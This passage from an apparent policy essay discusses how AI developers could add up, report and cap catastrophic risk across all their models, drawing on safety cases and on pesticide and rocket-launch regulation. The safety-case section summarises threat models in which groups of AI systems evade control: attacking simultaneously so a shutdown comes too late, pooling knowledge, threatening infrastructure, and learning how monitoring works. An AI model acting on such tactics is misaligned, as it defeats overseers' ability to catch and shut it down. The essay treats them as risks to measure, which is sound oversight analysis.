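| Published figure for the old model | 0.1 | None |
| Published figure for the newer model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum of the published figures | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Actual total | 1.1 | 1.25 |

The sum of the published figures falls by 9 percent, while the actual risk rises by 14 percent. Both published figures were correct when the developer calculated them, but the newer model has since gained a million users, and nobody has updated its figure. A portfolio total would avoid this error only if the developer recalculated it with the new user numbers.

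The risk could also fall if the old model had much weaker safeguards, because retiring it might lower the risk of misuse by more than the extra users raised other risks. If its users went to a rival instead, the developer's total would fall to 1.0 in 10,000, but the public might be no safer.

The developer may not need an exact total to make the decision. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a new AI system with the process it would replace, because the data for judging either one on its own are often missing. A developer could similarly ask whether the newer model would be riskier than the old one for the people about to switch. This is easier than estimating the company's total risk, and it shows whether that total would rise or fall. It doesn't show whether the total was acceptable to begin with.

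### Safety cases for a set of systems

Most evidence comes from tests of a single model, but it can support a conclusion about more than one model, as work on safety cases shows. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting, and several British industries use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the "AI macrosystem", meaning all the models, other software and people involved in a deployment. Its example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for restricting the service. Under this approach, the developer must show that the chance of a catastrophe over a set period is below a limit, such as 0.1 percent.

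The developer first describes the macrosystem, lists the outcomes it must prevent and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders can't steal the weights. It then divides the macrosystem into subsystems, for example one copy of a model and the classifier that monitors it. It argues that each subsystem is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting alone, then considers what the subsystems could do together. Tests of single models still provide much of the evidence, but the conclusion covers everything the developer proposes to deploy.

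Clymer and colleagues reject the formula for independent systems, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as a naive way to combine the subsystems. One reason is that a developer who catches a failed attempt would respond by restricting or shutting down similar systems. If it shuts down everything after the first attempt it catches, the chance that an attempt succeeds before that happens is roughly

P(succeeds) ÷ [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

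where both probabilities are for a single attempt.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 subsystems, and each has a 1 percent chance of making one attempt at a catastrophe. An attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, staff catch it 30 percent of the time, and otherwise it fails unnoticed. Each subsystem then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the formula for independent systems gives a total of 9.5 percent. If the attempts come one at a time and the developer shuts everything down when it first catches one, the total is only about 3 percent.

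The reduction comes from the company's response, so it would not appear in figures that rate each subsystem separately. It also depends on timing. If all the attempts came on the same day, the shutdown would be too late and the total would return to 9.5 percent. Clymer and colleagues list simultaneous attacks among the strategies groups of AI systems could use, along with pooling their knowledge and threatening to shut down infrastructure. They also warn that attempts aren't really independent, since systems that try and aren't caught may learn how the monitoring works.

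Ball and Ramakrishnan give a simpler example of a joint risk. A developer might have one model that is a very capable agent but has no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Each could pass its own assessment even though the two together might pose a serious risk.

Assessing interactions is the hardest part. A thorough test might require training a thousand AI systems to cooperate in taking over a mock company, which Clymer and colleagues acknowledge would be challenging. The boundary of the macrosystem is another problem. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), traditional safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries and stable designs, which modern AI systems lack. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that there is no standard way to list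 the dependencies between AI systems and the products built on them. A safety case for a single model also faces these difficulties, because the model depends on filters, software and staff, but it has fewer dependencies to describe.

METR uses both units. Its *Progress Report* (2026) called periodic assessments of a company "much more promising" for misalignment risk than assessments of a single model at release. METR ran two such periodic assessments in 2026, from February to March and from August to October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also evaluated individual models that year, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

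### Small steps and moving baselines

When a developer assesses one release at a time, risk can grow through a series of steps that each look acceptable. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, show how this can happen when developers report only the risk that a model adds to a baseline. The baseline can be pre-AI, meaning a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, or post-AI, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

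Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 10 in 10,000 without modern AI (the pre-AI baseline), 18 in 10,000 with existing models (the post-AI baseline), and 19 in 10,000 after a new release. The new model adds 1 in 10,000 to the post-AI baseline, but the risk is 9 in 10,000 above the pre-AI baseline. If five more releases each add 1 in 10,000, the chance reaches 24 in 10,000, but every report that uses the post-AI baseline at the time still gives an increase of 1 in 10,000.

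Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic and list tracking accumulated risk as an unsolved problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparisons with existing models could allow risk to grow exponentially. It objects especially to developers who justify a new open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one.

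Alaga and Chen's argument concerns baselines across the whole industry, so it does not directly support reporting a company-wide total. A developer could avoid the problem by using a pre-AI baseline, even if it reported one model at a time, and could still have the problem with a total if it subtracted the risk that its rivals' newest models already pose.

The choice of unit matters more when the baseline includes the developer's own earlier models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is often unclear whether it does. If the baseline does include them, each release raises it and makes the next model look safer. A portfolio total counts the earlier models as part of the risk instead of the baseline. It also captures growth in risk that comes only from greater use.

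Added risks are also hard to combine. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* argues that, with three to ten frontier developers, the risk that one of them adds should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply imagines three developers who each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and a 10 percent chance of making it safe enough. The outcome depends on whether the first system built is safe. If the developers' chances are independent, the total risk is about 89 percent, but removing one developer lowers it by only about 3 percentage points, because another would probably build the system anyway. All three could truthfully report a small added risk, and their figures would add up to about 9 percent, far below the total. The same gap can appear within one company if it measures the risk each model adds on top of all its others.

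### What a total can hide or get wrong

A total risk of 5 in 10,000 could come from five models at 1 in 10,000 each, or from one model at 4.6 in 10,000 and four at 0.1 in 10,000 each. In the second case, the developer could remove most of the risk by fixing one model, but readers couldn't learn that from the total. They could infer only that no single model's risk is above 5 in 10,000. The total can also stay level while one model gets more dangerous and another gets safer. A developer can prevent both problems by publishing the figures that make up the total, at least for the systems that contribute most.

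Totals also go out of date. thezvi objected that three to six months between reports is a long time when a company releases a model every two months, since one to three new models could appear before the next report. thezvi found the schedule much more sensible after learning that Anthropic also has to publish updates on significantly more capable models. These updates don't cover every change in the total, however.

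A more basic objection is that a total is a sum of guesses. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that even one model's absolute risk is hard to quantify, because catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and provide little data. Karnofsky gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If that much work can't settle one question about one kind of risk, a total for dozens of systems may look far more precise than it is.

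But most of the uncertainty in a company-wide total comes from the per-model estimates, not from adding them up. Suppose each of six models has an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000, and the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Each estimate then spans a factor of 100. Not knowing how the models' failures are related widens the total's range by a factor of at most six. The total is therefore not much less reliable than the per-model figures, as long as the developer hasn't left out any important systems.

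This defence works for the chance of a catastrophe but not for expected harm, which has no such upper limit. It also doesn't justify publishing a total to several decimal places. With inputs this uncertain, a developer could honestly give a range, or say which systems probably contribute most and whether the total has risen since the last report.

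## Limits on the total and how to report it

A limit on each model's risk doesn't limit a developer's total, because the developer can add models. If each of the developer's n models stays below a limit L, the sum of their risks can still approach n × L.

A risk budget puts a single limit, B, on the portfolio total. With a budget of 5 in 10,000 a year, a developer could run one fairly risky model or fifty very safe ones. The Canadian nuclear industry proposed goals for whole sites that work the same way.

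### Sharing a budget among models

Different teams build models months apart, and each team needs to know how much risk its own model may add. Checking the total before each release would not tell them this. The developer could divide the risk budget among models equally, by use, or by how much each model increases the total.

Suppose the budget is 5 in 10,000 a year and there are three models. Models A and B share a weakness, so mostly the same attackers would exploit either one. Each would pose a risk of 3 in 10,000 on its own, but together they pose 4 in 10,000. Model C poses a risk of 1 in 10,000, which doesn't overlap with the risk from A and B. The total therefore equals the budget of 5 in 10,000, although the three separate figures add up to 7.

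| In units of 1 in 10,000 per year | A | B | C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk on its own | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Equal parts of the budget | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Parts by use (60, 30 and 10 percent) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Increase caused, if A came before B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Increase caused, if B came before A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Equal shares are easy to calculate, but here A and B both exceed their shares even though the developer is within its budget. Adding a fourth model would cut every share to 1.25, so an existing model could exceed its share without having changed. A developer could also get an extra share by offering the same model under two names.

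Dividing the allowance among models by use removes that loophole, because two copies of a model get the same combined allowance as one. But harmless use would raise a model's allowance for weapons risk. An unreleased model with 200 users would get almost no allowance, however useful its work was.

The increase a model causes is the total with the model minus the total without it. These increases always add up to the actual total, but the size of each depends on the order in which the developer added the models. Models A and B are equally risky, yet whichever was added first accounts for three times as much of the budget as the other.

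If two models are dangerous only in combination, nearly all of their combined risk counts against the later one. In the earlier example of a two-step attack, each model alone posed a risk of 0.05 in 10,000, but together they posed a risk of 2.5 in 10,000. The first model would use up 0.05 in 10,000 of the risk budget, and the second would use up 2.45 in 10,000.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging each model's increase over every possible order. It assigns 2 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C. However, it requires a risk estimate for every combination of models, which means seven estimates for three models and more than half a million for 19.

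The increase in the total is the most useful number for a release decision, because it measures what the decision would change. But it is a poor guide to which models need fixing, since it can make an old model look worse than an identical new one.

### When a new model doesn't fit

Suppose the same developer wants to release model D, which would add 1 in 10,000 and bring the total to 6.

The developer could withhold D, which would keep the total at 5. This favours the models it released first, so D might have to wait even if it is much safer than A.

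It could retire another model. Because B overlaps with A, withdrawing B would lower the total by only 1, not 3. That would make just enough room for D, as long as B's ordinary users don't move to D and raise its risk.

Or it could improve a safeguard that several models share. If better filters cut the combined risk of A and B from 4 to 3, D would fit under the limit and no customer would lose a model. This is often the best choice, but the developer should show that the improvement works before it releases D. Otherwise the total could exceed the limit.

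### Pesticides: adding up what people are exposed to

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much of each pesticide may remain on each food. Since the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, it has had to be reasonably certain that people's total exposure to the pesticide, from all foods, drinking water and household uses such as lawn treatments, will do no harm. The EPA can therefore refuse a use on apples that would be safe by itself, if grapes and lawns already expose people to as much of the pesticide as is safe.

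The EPA must also consider the cumulative effect of different chemicals that are toxic in the same way. To add them up, it can convert each one into an equivalent amount of a reference chemical. If a pesticide is a tenth as toxic as the reference, 10 milligrams of it count as 1 milligram of the reference.

The EPA describes the limit as a "risk cup" that each use partly fills. Suppose existing uses fill 90 percent of the cup and a new one would take 15 percent. The manufacturer could give up the new use, drop an old one, or reduce the amount that farmers spray. An AI developer would have much the same choices.

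The calculation leaves out farm workers' exposure on the job, which the EPA handles separately, and it doesn't combine chemicals that harm people in unrelated ways. It also doesn't give a total for any company, because it groups chemicals by how they act, regardless of who makes them.

An AI regulator that copied this approach would add up the risk from all models that help attackers in the same way, whoever made them. This would work well for misuse, because attackers can switch between companies' models. It would work less well for sabotage inside a company, because that risk depends on how the company uses its own models.

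### Rocket launches: a limit for each flight

American launch rules limit expected casualties, the average number of people outside the operation whom a flight would seriously injure or kill. This is a form of expected harm, so a one-in-a-million chance of 100 casualties counts as 1 in 10,000 expected casualties. *Safety criteria*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets separate limits of 1 in 10,000 for a launch and for a reentry. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of injury from a single launch.

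The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast waves, at 30 in a million each. *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced them with one limit on the total risk from all three. Under the old rule, a launch with a risk of 40 in a million from debris alone would have failed, while one with 30 in a million from each hazard would have passed, despite having more than twice the total risk. An AI developer that rates sabotage and weapons risks separately could likewise add them and set one limit on the sum.

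The FAA adds up the hazards of one flight, but its limit doesn't cover the combined risk of all flights. The table shows how many casualties the rule would allow if every flight were exactly at the limit, though most are probably well below it.

| Licensed launches and reentries per year | Expected casualties per year at the limit | Average interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 204 (fiscal year 2025) | 0.02 | 49 years |
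| 282 (low forecast for 2036) | 0.03 | 35 years |
| 507 (high forecast for 2036) | 0.05 | 20 years |
| 10,000 (government expectation for 2035) | 1 | 1 year |

The first three flight figures come from the FAA (2026), and the last from its parent agency, the US Department of Transportation. Their forecasts for the mid-2030s differ by a factor of at least twenty, so nobody can say what yearly total the current limit will allow.

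Wilde (2014), in *Public Risk Criteria and Rationale for Commercial Launch and Reentry*, recommended the per-flight limit of 1 in 10,000 partly because it implied a worldwide total of about one casualty in 50 years from space operations. US-licensed flights alone would now reach that total if they were all at the limit. The FAA said in 2016 that it would periodically review the limit in light of the number of flights, among other things.

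The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), an advisory standard for American test ranges, recommends at most 1 in 10,000 expected casualties per mission and 30 in 10,000 per year. Thirty missions at the per-mission limit would therefore reach the yearly limit. Cape Canaveral had 76 licensed launches in fiscal year 2025, and a range that busy would have to keep its average below about 0.4 in 10,000 per mission. The same structure would suit AI developers well, because a per-model limit would stop a single very dangerous release and a yearly limit would stop many individually acceptable releases from adding up to an unacceptable total.

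### What counts as one flight

The risk a per-flight rule allows also depends on what regulators count as a flight. The FAA treated SpaceX's Starship test flights, which stopped just short of orbit, as single launches with a single limit. An orbital mission that returns to Earth gets one limit for the launch and another for the reentry. SpaceX asked for the same treatment, and the FAA agreed in July 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). This doubled the allowance to 2 in 10,000.

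The FAA had a good reason. If Starship reached orbit and then failed, it could come down almost anywhere. The FAA estimated the risk of such a fall at 40 to 50 times the normal limit. Stopping short of orbit meant any debris would almost certainly land in the Indian Ocean.

But the FAA had explained in 2016 that it licenses only deliberate reentries. If a vehicle breaks down in orbit and later falls at random, that risk counts towards neither the launch limit nor the reentry limit. This means that no limit can apply to what may be a mission's largest risk. An AI developer's account of its risks could similarly omit the theft of a model.

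Small risks from individual satellites can add up to a large total. US government guidance since 2001 has been to keep the risk of a casualty from a large object's reentry below 1 in 10,000. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023) notes that communications regulators assess spacecraft one at a time, which "does not account for cumulative risk." It estimates that satellites from 12 planned constellations could cause 0.6 casualties a year by 2035, the number expected from 6,000 reentries a year if each were at the guideline's limit.

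More than 85 percent of the predicted risk came from SpaceX's Starlink satellites, assuming that some pieces would reach the ground. SpaceX says the satellites burn up completely and called the analysis "deeply flawed," according to The Week's *Yes, satellites could fall from the sky*. The FAA expects little increase over the current risk if SpaceX is right. Most of this total therefore depends on one disputed assumption about a design that thousands of satellites share. An AI developer's total could depend just as heavily on an assumption about a filter that its models share.

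### Proposed numerical limits for AI

Proposals for numerical limits on AI risk use different units. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* discusses limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company would accept in a single decision, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators, when certifying a deployment, compare the developer's risk estimates with limits set in advance. They leave the level of those limits to policymakers.

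Both approaches could allow a total risk of n × L, since a company may make many decisions or deploy many models. The safety case method of Clymer and colleagues is closer to a budget because it sets one limit for a whole deployment.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks each company to state the most risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. It gave OpenAI 16 percent for setting a risk tolerance, with partial credit for defining severe harm. The paper grades companies, but a company could still meet this request with a per-model limit. OpenAI, for example, could set a maximum risk for biological weapons and check each new model against it separately. For that maximum to limit the company's total risk, OpenAI would have to say that it covers all its systems together over a stated period.

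### Adding up ratings in words

Developers who prefer words to numbers could still have a budget if they gave each word a range. Suppose "very low" means between 0.1 and 1 in 10,000 per year, and "low" means between 1 and 10 in 10,000. The table shows the total for systems that are all rated "very low" and whose risks don't overlap.

| Number of "very low" systems | Possible total (in 10,000 per year) | Correct rating of the total |
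| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 to 1 | Very low |
| 5 | 0.5 to 5 | Very low or low |
| 10 | 1 to 10 | Low |
| 20 | 2 to 20 | Low or higher |

Five "very low" risks may add up to a "low" one, depending on where each falls within its range. Ten risks that don't overlap always add up to a "low" one. If the risks overlapped completely, even twenty together could still be "very low".

The lower end of the range also matters. If "very low" meant anything below 1 in 10,000, twenty systems with that rating could pose almost no risk combined, and readers could work out only the highest possible total. A developer that has numerical estimates should add them up before choosing a word for the total.

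### A specimen table

The table below shows what a company-wide report could contain. The developer and all the numbers are invented.

**Specimen: chance of materially contributing to at least one catastrophe, in units of 1 in 10,000**

| Item | Best estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship model, public service | 0.6 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Flagship model, used inside the company | 0.5 | 0.1 to 2 |
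| Flagship variant with fewer refusals, approved customers | 0.3 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Previous flagship, public service | 0.3 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Seven older models, public service | 0.2 | 0.1 to 1 |
| About 400 customers' fine-tunes, hosted by the company | 0.4 | 0.1 to 2 |
| Unreleased research model | 0.7 | 0.1 to 4 |
| Common causes: failure of the shared filters, theft of several models | 1.0 | 0.2 to 7 |
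| **Total** | **4** | **1 to 20** |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 | |
| Coverage date | 15 December 2026 | |
| Catastrophe | At least 1,000 deaths from one incident | |
| Left out | A model still in training; rivals' models trained on the company's outputs | |

Each system's row contains only the risk specific to that system. A failure that would affect several systems at once belongs in the row for common causes, so the total counts it once. For simplicity, the specimen assumes that the remaining risks don't overlap.

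The separate row also lets readers see why the figures in system cards may not add up to the total. A card for the flagship's public service should include the common causes, because they could make that system fail too. If they could affect all seven groups equally, the flagship's figure would be 1.6 instead of 0.6, and the seven groups' figures would add up to 10, although the total is 4.

The range for the total runs from the sum of all the low ends to the sum of all the high ends, which allows for a single mistake that affects every estimate.

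With a limit of 5 in 10,000, this developer would pass on its best estimate, but the risk could be four times the limit at the top of the range. The Range Commanders Council lets analysts ignore uncertainty if the estimated risk is less than a third of the limit, which here would be about 1.7 in 10,000. Above that, they should work out the uncertainty before they approve the launch. The specimen's total of 4 in 10,000 would need this analysis, and the large range for common causes would be a good place to start.

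### Cost and false precision

The FAA rounds expected casualties to one significant digit because it considers further digits meaningless. A launch estimated at 149 in a million therefore rounds down to the limit of 100 in a million and passes. ACTA, an engineering company, objected that this raised the limit by about half. The FAA replied that the estimates were too uncertain for the difference to matter. The Delta II rocket had failed 9 times in 227 launches, yet valid methods put its chance of failure anywhere from under 2 percent to over 4 percent.

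Without such a record, even one significant digit may be too precise for an AI risk estimate. Developers should also add the per-model figures before rounding. If twelve models each have a risk of 1.4 in 10,000 and the developer rounds each to 1 in 10,000, the sum is 12 in 10,000 instead of almost 17.

Experience won't quickly show that a total is wrong. The FAA says that more than 1,170 licensed or permitted launches and reentries have caused no injuries or deaths among the public. But if every flight had carried ten times the risk limit, there would still have been about a 30 percent chance of no casualties. A clean record is even weaker evidence for AI. A developer with a yearly catastrophe risk of 4 in 10,000 has a 99.6 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, and if its true risk were ten times higher, the chance would still be 96 percent.

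A budget therefore gives developers a reason to choose convenient estimates, which may be impossible to disprove. Outside reviewers could at least check that the list of systems is complete, the amounts of use are right, and the method hasn't changed since the last report. A developer that switched methods could publish the new total using both the old and new methods.

Preparing the table would cost a large developer much less than a nuclear site study, since it already tests its main models and keeps records of their use. Most of the extra work would be testing variants and fine-tunes and finding out which safeguards they share. For a small company with two models, a list of systems and a rough range might be enough.

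Publishing every row could also help attackers by showing them which systems the developer considers least safe. The developer could give regulators the full table and combine some rows in the public version, as long as the public total still included them.
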